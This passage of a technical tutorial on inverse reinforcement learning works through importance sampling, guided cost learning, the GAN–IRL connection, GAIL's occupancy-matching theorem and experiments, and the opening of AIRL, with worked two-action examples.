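That sum is infeasible to compute for a real robot. One task in the paper lasts 100 steps, with a torque for each of seven joints at every step. If each torque could take only three values, there would already be $3^7=2{,}187$ actions per step and about $10^{334}$ action sequences. Soft value iteration iterates over states instead of action sequences, but this task's state has 32 dimensions, and allowing ten values for each would give $10^{32}$ states. The transition probabilities for a plate sliding into a rack are also unknown.

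### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a sum over one distribution using samples from another. Let $q(\tau)$ be the trajectory distribution of any policy the learner can run. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average:

$$Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau e^{R_\theta(\tau)}=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}\big[w(\tau)\big],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}.$$

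The learner can therefore run the policy $M$ times and average the *importance weights* $w(\tau_j)$. Trajectories that the policy produces too rarely, compared with their reward, get large weights to make up for it. Differentiating the objective with this estimate in place gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac{\sum_j w(\tau_j)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w(\tau_j)}.$$

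This is the maximum-entropy gradient, with a weighted average over the current policy's trajectories standing in for the soft-optimal policy's average.

Computing the weights doesn't require a model of the environment. If transitions are random, the approximate model from 2008 multiplies $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$ by the transition probabilities. The same factors appear in $q(\tau)$, so they cancel, leaving $w(\tau)=e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to learn rewards for language-model reasoning, where $\pi$ gives the probability of each piece of text, and works with logarithms throughout to avoid numerical instability.

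### Good and bad samplers

The estimate is correct on average for any policy that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, but its reliability depends heavily on the policy. In the two-action example, let $r(A)=\ln4$ and $r(B)=0$, which match the expert's 80/20 split, so $Z=4+1=5$. The table compares three samplers. Its last column gives the number of samples needed to bring the standard deviation of the estimate down to 10% of $Z$.

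| Sampler's chance of picking A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average weight | Standard deviation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| 1% | 400 | 1.01 | 5 | 39.7 | about 6,300 |

With 50 samples, the third sampler has a 60% chance of never picking A, and its estimate of $Z$ is then 1.01. If it picks A once, the estimate is 9.0, and no possible estimate is close to the true value of 5.

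A missed action also makes the gradient estimate wrong. These rewards already fit the expert, so the gradient for A's reward should be zero. If the samples contain no A, the estimated gradient is $0.8-0=0.8$, and the update raises $r(A)$. The next update does the same, because $r(A)$ appears in the first term of the objective but not in the estimate of $Z$, so the estimated objective has no maximum.

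The problem grows quickly with the length of the task. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the sampler, provided the log weights stay fairly close to their average. For one 80/20 choice and a coin-flipping sampler, that divergence is 0.193. For 100 such choices it is 19.3, which requires about 230 million trajectories. A sampler that picks A 75% of the time has a total divergence of only 0.70, so a handful of trajectories would be enough. Requiring a small variance would suggest about $2\times10^{13}$ trajectories for the coin-flipper, but Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this criterion can be far too pessimistic. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the variance, whereas the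 KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the large ones.

The best sampler is the one in the table's first row. If $q(\tau)=e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z$, every weight equals $Z$ and a single trajectory gives the exact answer. When actions have certain outcomes, this is the trajectory distribution of the soft-optimal policy, which is the very thing the algorithm was trying not to compute. But the learner can approach it gradually. For any sampler,

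$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\log Z(\theta)-\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big]+H(q)\Big),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the sampler's trajectories. $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the sampler's expected reward plus entropy brings it closer to the ideal. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus does this, and the policy it trains is also the learner's attempt at the task.

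Policy training, however, reduces the KL divergence from sampler to target, while the number of samples needed depends on the divergence from target to sampler. Suppose two routes are equally good and the sampler only ever takes one of them. The first divergence is $\log2\approx0.69$, but the second is infinite. Every sampled trajectory has the same weight, so the estimate looks stable even though it is half the true $Z$. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights for similar reasons.

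### The algorithm

Finn and colleagues reverse the usual nesting and update the reward inside the training of the policy:

1. Start with a controller that moves at random, or one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller a few times and add the new trajectories to a store of all those collected so far.
3. Take several gradient steps on the reward. For each step, draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch of stored trajectories, add the demonstrations to the stored ones, and compute the weighted gradient above.
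4. Improve the controller for the new reward plus entropy, using the latest trajectories, and return to step 2.

At the end, the algorithm returns both the reward and the controller.

Adding the demonstrations in step 3 keeps the reward from growing without limit. If a sample of A is present, the estimate of $\log Z$ eventually grows by nearly 1 for each unit added to $r(A)$, while the first term of the objective grows by only 0.8, so raising $r(A)$ further lowers the objective. Finn and colleagues report that without this step the objective frequently became unbounded in practice. Because the samples now come from several sources, the algorithm computes their weights using the average of the densities of all the controllers that contributed. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations because the human's true density is unknown.

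For step 4, "Guided Cost Learning" uses a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. It fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the recent trajectories, solves for the best controller under that model, and limits the KL divergence between the new controller and the old one. The limit keeps the new controller near the recent trajectories, the only region where the linear model is accurate, and stops it from overfitting to poor early versions of the reward.

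Many different neural-network rewards can fit a few dozen demonstrations, so the reward needs further constraints. One penalty encourages the reward to change at a steady rate along each trajectory. Another encourages it to rise as a demonstration proceeds, which suits tasks where the aim is to reach a goal. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the robot failed to insert the peg when training omitted the first penalty. Gleave and Toyer consider such penalties necessary for the method to work in practice, and note that they suit the paper's goal-reaching tasks particularly well.

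### The robot experiments

Finn and colleagues first compared the algorithm with two earlier sampling methods, relative entropy and path integral inverse reinforcement learning, on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from policies trained on a known cost. Guided cost learning generally managed harder tasks than either earlier method. Drawing more samples mostly didn't help the earlier methods, because they drew all their samples from a fixed distribution.

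The physical experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task it had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack, and in the other it had to pour almonds from one cup into another that it could locate only by camera. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. A hand-written cost function for the plate task produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. The pouring score is the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

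| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning: controller trained alongside the reward | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Guided cost learning used 90 sampled trajectories for the dish, compared with 100 for the relative entropy method. For the two cup positions, it used 75 and 130, compared with 150 for each. These results support the adaptive sampler, but they cover only two tasks and few test positions.

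The last column shows weaker results for the reward itself. On the pouring task, a new controller trained on the finished reward delivered only about a third of the almonds. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex motions the learned reward tends to describe the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward. They also tried and failed to learn rewards directly from camera pixels.

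A smaller experiment tested the role of the weights, using 40 demonstrations of a point mass moving to a target, drawn from known distributions. The full algorithm's trajectories had a KL divergence of 231 from the true distribution, summed over 100 steps, or 273 when it had to estimate the demonstrations' density. Without the weights, it found a similar average path but greatly overestimated the variation around it, and without the entropy term it produced no variation.

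### Generative adversarial networks

Guided cost learning alternates between a reward that separates demonstrations from samples and a policy that tries to score well on that reward. Image generation had already produced a similar arrangement. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, consists of two models. The *generator* turns random noise into samples, such as pictures. The *discriminator* $D(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ is real data instead of the generator's work. They play a min-max game:

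$$\min_q\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the data and $q$ is the generator's. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D^*(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Putting this back into the formula gives $-\log4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is smallest when the two match. In the two-action example with a coin-flipping generator, $D^*$ is 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. Both values move to 0.5 as the generator approaches the expert.

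A standard discriminator has to learn the whole ratio from examples. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, note that when the generator is a policy, its density $q(\tau)$ is available and can go straight into the formula. A maximum-entropy model takes the place of the unknown $p$:

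$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $Z$ is a parameter of the discriminator, trained along with the reward. This way of treating the normalising constant comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by classifying data against samples from a known noise distribution, as *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) explains. The optimal discriminator now has $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z=p(\tau)$ for any generator. In the two-action example, the best reward difference is $\ln4$ for all three samplers in the first table.

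### The three steps of the equivalence

Finn and colleagues prove that training this GAN carries out a version of guided cost learning. Let $\mu=\frac12p+\frac12q$ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, and let $\tilde\mu(\tau)=\frac1{2Z}e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\frac12q(\tau)$ be the estimate of its density that uses the current model for the demonstrations. Substituting $D_\theta$ into the discriminator's loss, which is minus the objective of the game, gives

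$$\log Z-\mathbb E_p[R_\theta]-\mathbb E_q[\log q]+2\,\mathbb E_\mu[\log\tilde\mu]+\log4.$$

**The fitted constant estimates the partition function.** Only the first and fourth terms depend on $Z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate with demonstrations mixed into the samples.

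**The reward gradients agree.** Differentiating the discriminator's loss with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$-\mathbb E_p[\nabla_\theta R_\theta]+\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The sampled maximum-entropy loss is $-\mathbb E_p[R_\theta]+\log\mathbb E_\mu[e^{R_\theta}/\tilde\mu]$. Its derivative is the same if we hold $\tilde\mu$ fixed during differentiation, as we should with importance weights, and $Z$ has the value from the previous step.

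The match is with the sampled loss, which can differ from the exact one. In the two-action example, with both rewards at zero and a sampler that picks each action with equal probability, the exact gradient for A's reward is 0.3, but this discriminator gives 0.15 because it treats the demonstrations as draws from the current model and so overestimates how often that model picks A. Goodfellow (2014) had already derived this factor of one half in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* for the case where the generator is a copy of the current model. In that case, the factor changes only the step size. With other samplers, the gradient's direction can change too, although both gradients vanish once the model matches the expert.

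**The generator's loss is cost minus entropy.** GAN training commonly uses one of two generator losses, $\log(1-D)$ or $-\log D$. Finn and colleagues add them together, and the shared denominator of the two expressions cancels:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log(1-D_\theta)-\log D_\theta\big]=\log Z-\mathbb E_q[R_\theta]-H(q).$$

The generator treats $Z$ as fixed, so minimising this loss maximises expected reward plus entropy, just as guided cost learning does in step 4.

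### Conditions and limits

The argument works only if the generator's density can be computed. This holds for a policy, because its action probabilities are explicit, but not for a typical image generator, which transforms noise through a network. The transition probabilities must also cancel between $e^{R_\theta}/Z$ and $q$. Finn and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and remark that the analysis largely carries over to random ones, since the reward doesn't affect the transition probabilities. But this is still the model that failed on RiskyPath, so Gleave and Toyer treat guided cost learning as well-founded only for deterministic environments. Text generation is such an environment, because adding a given word to a passage always produces the same longer passage.

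The equivalence also doesn't show whether training converges. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence for GANs when the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the generator's distribution. Their proof relies on convexity, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, whose training adjusts parameters instead. Goodfellow adds that alternating partial updates might oscillate. Finn and colleagues suggest that a reward whose optimum doesn't depend on the generator may make training more stable, but they report no experiments on this. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later tested the trajectory-level GAN and found that it learned very poorly. Wu and colleagues also saw instability in preliminary experiments, and reduced it by adding corrected versions of the policy's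 own trajectories to the expert data.

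## GAIL: matching the expert's occupancy measure

On the almond-pouring task, guided cost learning produced a useful controller but not a useful reward. If the user wants only a policy, the learner may not need to fit a reward at all. Ho and Ermon prove that running inverse reinforcement learning, then ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward it finds, gives the same policy as solving a direct matching problem. In that problem, the policy keeps its occupancy measure close to the expert's while staying as random as possible. The meaning of "close" depends on how the inverse reinforcement learning step penalises rewards, and one choice of penalty leads to their algorithm, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL).

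### Adding a penalty on the reward

Ho and Ermon start from maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but they allow the reward to be any function of state and action. A reward this flexible can overfit a handful of demonstrations, so they add a penalty $\psi(r)$, called a *regulariser*. In terms of rewards (the paper uses costs), the first stage solves

$$\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\min_r\;\psi(r)+\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)+H(\pi)\big]-J_r(\pi_E).$$

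The second stage, $\mathrm{RL}(r)$, returns the soft-optimal policy for the reward found in the first stage. The penalty must be convex in the reward values, but it need not be convex in the weights of a neural network that computes them. It may also be infinite for some rewards, which rules them out.

The theorem needs one more definition. The *convex conjugate* of $\psi$ is

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_r\;\big[x\cdot r-\psi(r)\big].$$

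If $x$ is the difference $\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi$, then $x\cdot r$ is the imitation gap under reward $r$. The conjugate $\psi^*(x)$ is therefore the largest value, over all rewards, of this gap minus the penalty $\psi(r)$. With the quadratic penalty $\psi(r)=\frac12\|r\|^2$, for example, the maximising reward is $x$ itself and $\psi^*(x)=\frac12\|x\|^2$. For the coin-flipping learner in the two-action example, $x=(0.3,-0.3)$ and the conjugate is 0.09.

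Ho and Ermon's theorem says that

$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big)=\arg\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi).$$

### The proof

The first step is to replace policies with occupancy measures, which correspond to them one to one apart from choices in unvisited states. The causal entropy becomes

$$\bar H(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\log\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho(s,a)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the total of the entries for state $s$.

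Both sides of the theorem now involve the same function,

$$M(\rho,r)=-\bar H(\rho)+r\cdot(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho)-\psi(r),$$

which the learner wants to make small and the reward wants to make large. The two sides optimise it in different orders.

On the right-hand side, the reward $r$ is chosen after $\rho$. Maximising $M$ over $r$ for a fixed $\rho$ gives $-\bar H(\rho)+\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho)$. Let $\rho_A$ be the occupancy measure that minimises this expression.

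On the left-hand side, minimising $M$ over $\rho$ for a fixed $r$ gives minus the objective of the first stage, so the recovered reward $\tilde r$ maximises this minimum. The second stage then finds an occupancy measure $\tilde\rho$ that minimises $M(\rho,\tilde r)$, because the terms without $\rho$ don't affect the choice. It remains to show that $\rho_A=\tilde\rho$.

In general, the order of a minimum and a maximum matters, but here a minimax theorem, which *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) identifies as Sion's, ensures that both orders give the same value. It applies because the valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set, and because $M$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $r$. The need for convexity is why the problem is written in terms of occupancy measures instead of policies. Expected return is linear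 in the occupancy measure, but in a task with several steps it contains products of the policy's probabilities, so the problem is not convex in the policy. Concavity in $r$ comes from the convexity of $\psi$. Since the two orders agree, $(\rho_A,\tilde r)$ is a saddle point, and $\rho_A$ also minimises $M(\rho,\tilde r)$.

So $\rho_A$ and $\tilde\rho$ both minimise the same function, and they must be equal if it has only one minimiser. The proof uses the *strict* concavity of causal entropy to show that it does. When we average two occupancy measures, the resulting policy in each state is a weighted average of the two policies. Its entropy exceeds the same weighted average of their entropies unless the two policies agree there. If they agree in every state they visit, they have the same occupancy measure. In the two-action example, "always A" and "always B" each have zero entropy, while their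 average is a coin flip with an entropy of 0.693.

Without the entropy term, the last step fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first stage could then return the zero reward, so the second stage could return any policy. They also prove that other functions can replace entropy, since any strictly convex function of the action probabilities gives a strictly convex function of the occupancy measure.

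The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the first stage has a solution. As before, if the expert always picks A, the first stage has no solution without a penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the slope of the entropy, which becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero.

### No penalty, and a restricted class of rewards

Suppose first that $\psi$ is constant. If the learner's occupancy measure differs from the expert's at any state-action pair, a reward of large enough magnitude there makes the difference in expected return arbitrarily large, so $\psi^*$ is infinite. It is finite only at $x=0$, so the learner must match the expert exactly. The reward values are then Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint $\rho(s,a)=\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)$. Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of an occupancy-matching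 problem. Older algorithms such as Ziebart's perform *dual ascent* on this problem, solving the learner's full reinforcement learning problem before each update to the multipliers.

Exact matching is also the wrong goal when the data are limited. Four of the recordings that Ho and Ermon used for a simulated running robot together contain about 200 state-action pairs, each described by 23 numbers. A learner that matched them exactly could never visit any other pair.

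Even with unlimited data, exact matching guarantees less when several agents interact. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) describes a two-player game, adapted from earlier work, in which the learners match the experts' occupancy measure perfectly but act differently in a state the experts never visit. The experts' policies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither expert could gain by changing policy alone. But one of the learners could gain by steering the game into the unvisited state. The gain is at least $1/(1-\gamma)-1$. When $\gamma=0.9$, this is 9, and the maximum possible return is 10.

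Now let $\psi$ be zero for rewards in some convex class $\mathcal R$ and infinite outside it. The conjugate becomes

$$\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big],$$

which is the apprenticeship-learning objective. Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and Schapire's therefore both fit the theorem, with an entropy term added. This also explains how they can fail to imitate. The procedure has to express the expert's behaviour as a reward in $\mathcal R$, and a few hand-picked features may not be enough. If the only feature in the two-action example has the same value for A and B, every policy has a gap of zero, and the entropy term picks the coin flip.

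### The GAIL regulariser

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows very flexible rewards but doesn't insist on an exact match to a small sample. Their choice, again written for rewards, is

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\Big]$$

if $r$ is positive everywhere, and infinity otherwise. The term in square brackets is smallest at $r=\log2\approx0.69$, where it equals 1.39. It rises steeply as the reward approaches zero, reaching 2.45 at $r=0.1$, and for large rewards it is close to $r$ itself. The penalty thus discourages rewards that give the expert's own behaviour almost no credit. Because it averages over the expert's data, it adapts to the demonstrations, unlike a fixed reward class.

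The formula looks arbitrary until we compute its conjugate. Each state-action pair contributes

$$(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)\,r-\rho_{\pi_E}\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big]=\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-e^{-r})-\rho_\pi\,r.$$

Now define $D=1-e^{-r}$, so that $r=-\log(1-D)$. As $r$ ranges over the positive numbers, $D$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the contribution becomes $\rho_{\pi_E}\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$. Summing over all pairs gives

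$$\psi^*_{\mathrm{GA}}(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)=\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the GAN discriminator's objective, with state-action pairs in place of images. Searching over rewards now means training a classifier to distinguish the expert's pairs from the learner's.

The result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for GANs therefore carries over. The best classifier is $D^*=\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$, and substituting it back yields a Jensen-Shannon divergence, plus a constant that doesn't affect the policy. With occupancy measures normalised to sum to 1 inside the divergence, the GAIL problem is

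$$\min_\pi\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The theorem has $\lambda=1$, but Ho and Ermon treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable weight and mostly set it to zero, because a positive weight makes the learner more random and its match to the expert less exact. They call the divergence a squared metric, and *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) likewise notes that its square root is a true distance. The divergence is therefore zero only when the two occupancy measures are identical, so GAIL can in principle imitate any expert exactly, which a small reward class can't guarantee.

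The same construction turns other classification losses into penalties, and these lead to other f-divergences.

Papers differ in what $D$ stands for. Here it is the probability that a pair came from the expert, while Ho and Ermon use it for the probability that the pair came from the learner. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, follow the first convention when they restate the theory and the second in their training objective.

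### The two-action example

Suppose the learner flips a coin between A and B, while the expert picks A 80% of the time. The best discriminator and the resulting rewards are

| | Expert | Learner | $D^*$ | Reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | $0.8/1.3\approx0.62$ | 0.96 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | $0.2/0.7\approx0.29$ | 0.34 |

The learner gets a higher reward for A, so it should pick A more often. If we hold $D^*$ fixed, the derivative of the discriminator's objective with respect to $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is $\log(1-D^*)$, which is minus the reward. Raising the expected reward slightly therefore lowers the divergence.

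Each set of rewards is valid only near the policy that produced it, which is why Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function. A learner that maximised the current rewards would always pick A and overshoot the expert. If it picked A 99% of the time, the best discriminator would change, and the rewards would become 0.59 for A and 3.04 for B.

### The algorithm

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy, with weights $\theta$, and another for the discriminator, with weights $w$. It starts with the expert's trajectories and initial values for both sets of weights, then repeats three steps:

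1. **Sample.** Run the current policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
2. **Update the discriminator.** Take a gradient step on $w$ that increases the average of $\log D_w$ over the expert's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D_w)$ over the learner's. This is ordinary training of a binary classifier.
3. **Update the policy.** Give each sampled pair the reward $-\log(1-D_w(s,a))$, using the new discriminator. For each pair, estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of rewards from that point on. Then change $\theta$ in a direction that raises the probability of actions with a high $Q$, based on the gradient
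$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big]+\lambda\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta).$$

The third step uses *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the sampled states. This limit protects the policy from noise in the gradient estimate and keeps it near the region where the current rewards are valid. The entropy gradient needs no special treatment, because Ho and Ermon show that it has the same form as the gradient for a fixed reward of $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$.

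None of the steps requires transition probabilities, a partition function or a soft-optimal policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the policy step as a black box that takes a policy and a reward and returns a better policy, so other reinforcement-learning methods can replace TRPO. The theorem concerns the best discriminator for each policy, but the algorithm takes only one gradient step towards it before updating the policy again.

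Ho and Ermon remark that guided cost learning alternates in a similar way to GAIL, though their derivations are completely different. Guided cost learning saves simulator time by fitting dynamics models, but GAIL doesn't depend on the accuracy of such models.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, an arm with two joints, to Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The expert for each task was a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

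The baselines were behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship-learning methods, one with Abbeel and Ng's reward class and one with Syed and Schapire's. GAIL and the baselines all used the same policy network, and the three methods that needed a simulator had the same amount of interaction with it. The table shows the paper's results for the smallest dataset on each physics task, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

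| Task (demonstrations) | Behavioural cloning | Abbeel–Ng class | Syed–Schapire class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
| Hopper (4) | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker (4) | 0 | 54 | 74 | 73 |
| Ant (4) | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Humanoid (80) | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| Reacher (4) | 82 | not reported | not reported | −61 |

Apart from Reacher, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance for nearly every combination of task and dataset size. Behavioural cloning improved with more data on most tasks but stayed below 60% on Humanoid even with 240 demonstrations. The apprenticeship methods did worse than a random policy on Ant at every dataset size, which fits the earlier point about restrictive reward classes.

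On Reacher, behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL. With four demonstrations, it came fairly close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy on average. Adding an entropy term with $\lambda=0.001$ raised GAIL's score there to 28, a statistically significant improvement. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods were about equal.

On the three classic problems, the paper's table shows the Abbeel–Ng method slightly ahead of GAIL in four of the twelve comparisons, by margins well within the spread of the scores, although the text says GAIL always beat the baselines. The scores for each classic problem and for Reacher are averaged over seven training runs. For the other five tasks, the paper reports only the variation between trajectories, which doesn't show how much the results depend on the random starting weights.

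GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. The Humanoid policy trained on 75 million simulated state-action pairs (1,500 batches of 50,000) to imitate about 4,000 recorded ones. Ho and Ermon say that GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which uses no simulator time, and Song and colleagues later did so in their multi-agent version. In one of their tasks, where one agent had to tell another which landmark to reach, that version matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning fell well short with 400.

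### Why the final discriminator is no use as a reward

The reward that GAIL trains its policy on may be useless for training another policy. If training succeeds completely, with $\lambda=0$, the two occupancy measures are equal, and $D^*=\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$ is one half for every pair that either agent visits. The reward for all these pairs is then $\log2\approx0.69$, for A and B alike. In a task that never ends, every policy that stays among these pairs has the same expected return, so a new learner could not use the reward to choose between them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason why GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

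If the task can end early, a constant positive reward is misleading. A learner that collects 0.69 at every step gets the most reward by delaying the end, even if the expert was trying to finish quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the related point that GAIL doesn't guarantee that the expert's trajectories are optimal under the discriminator's reward.

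In practice, training rarely reaches this ideal. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports a test in which a policy learned to walk from 74 motion clips. The experimenters paused the policy at three stages of training and retrained the discriminator against it. Each time, the discriminator quickly learned to separate the policy's motions from the recorded ones almost perfectly. Such a discriminator contains information about the remaining differences between one particular policy and the expert, but it doesn't describe what the expert was trying to achieve.

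Other occupancy-matching methods also have trouble recovering rewards. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) tested IQ-Learn on simulated records of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. As the number of trajectories increased from 50 to 5,000, the average error in IQ-Learn's recovered reward stayed between 112% and 119%, while the error of the paper's own method fell from 3.4% to 0.1%. The paper's method explicitly requires the *Bellman equation* to hold, meaning that the value of an action must equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Matching occupancy measures doesn't guarantee this.

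The trajectory discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues also outputs one half once the learner matches the expert, but its formula contains the reward as a separate term, which still varies between trajectories. GAIL's discriminator is a single unrestricted network, so it has no separate reward term to extract.

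## AIRL: building the discriminator so that a reward can be recovered

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) compares single state-action pairs, as GAIL does, but its discriminator contains a separate reward term, as in the trajectory-level GAN of Finn, Christiano and colleagues. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced it to produce a reward that still works after the environment changes. If someone moves a wall in a maze, a copied policy walks into it, but an agent that trains on a good reward can find another route.

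### The discriminator and the policy's reward

The AIRL discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the learner's own probability of the action, so training the discriminator adjusts only $f$.

The learner's reward for a pair is $\log D-\log(1-D)$. As in the trajectory-level GAN, the shared denominator cancels:

$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

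(The paper's background section gives this reward the opposite sign, but its algorithm and proofs use the sign shown here.) The policy step therefore maximises $J_f(\pi)+H(\pi)$, which is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward.

The algorithm repeats GAIL's three steps with this discriminator and this reward. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for the policy step in their continuous tasks, as in GAIL. They also kept the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples, which GAIL does not do. Without these older samples, the reward can lose the information that guided earlier versions of the policy, which makes it hard to train a new agent from scratch with that reward.

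In the two-action example with a coin-flipping learner, the best discriminator is again 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. This requires $f(A)=\log0.8\approx-0.22$ and $f(B)=\log0.2\approx-1.61$, so the learner receives 0.47 for A and $-0.92$ for B. Once the learner picks A 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and $D$ is one half everywhere, as in GAIL. But $f$ has not changed, so $f(A)-f(B)$ is still $\ln4$, the same reward difference as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

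### Why $f$ is the advantage and not the reward

With several states, the best $f$ for a fixed learner is

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)},$$

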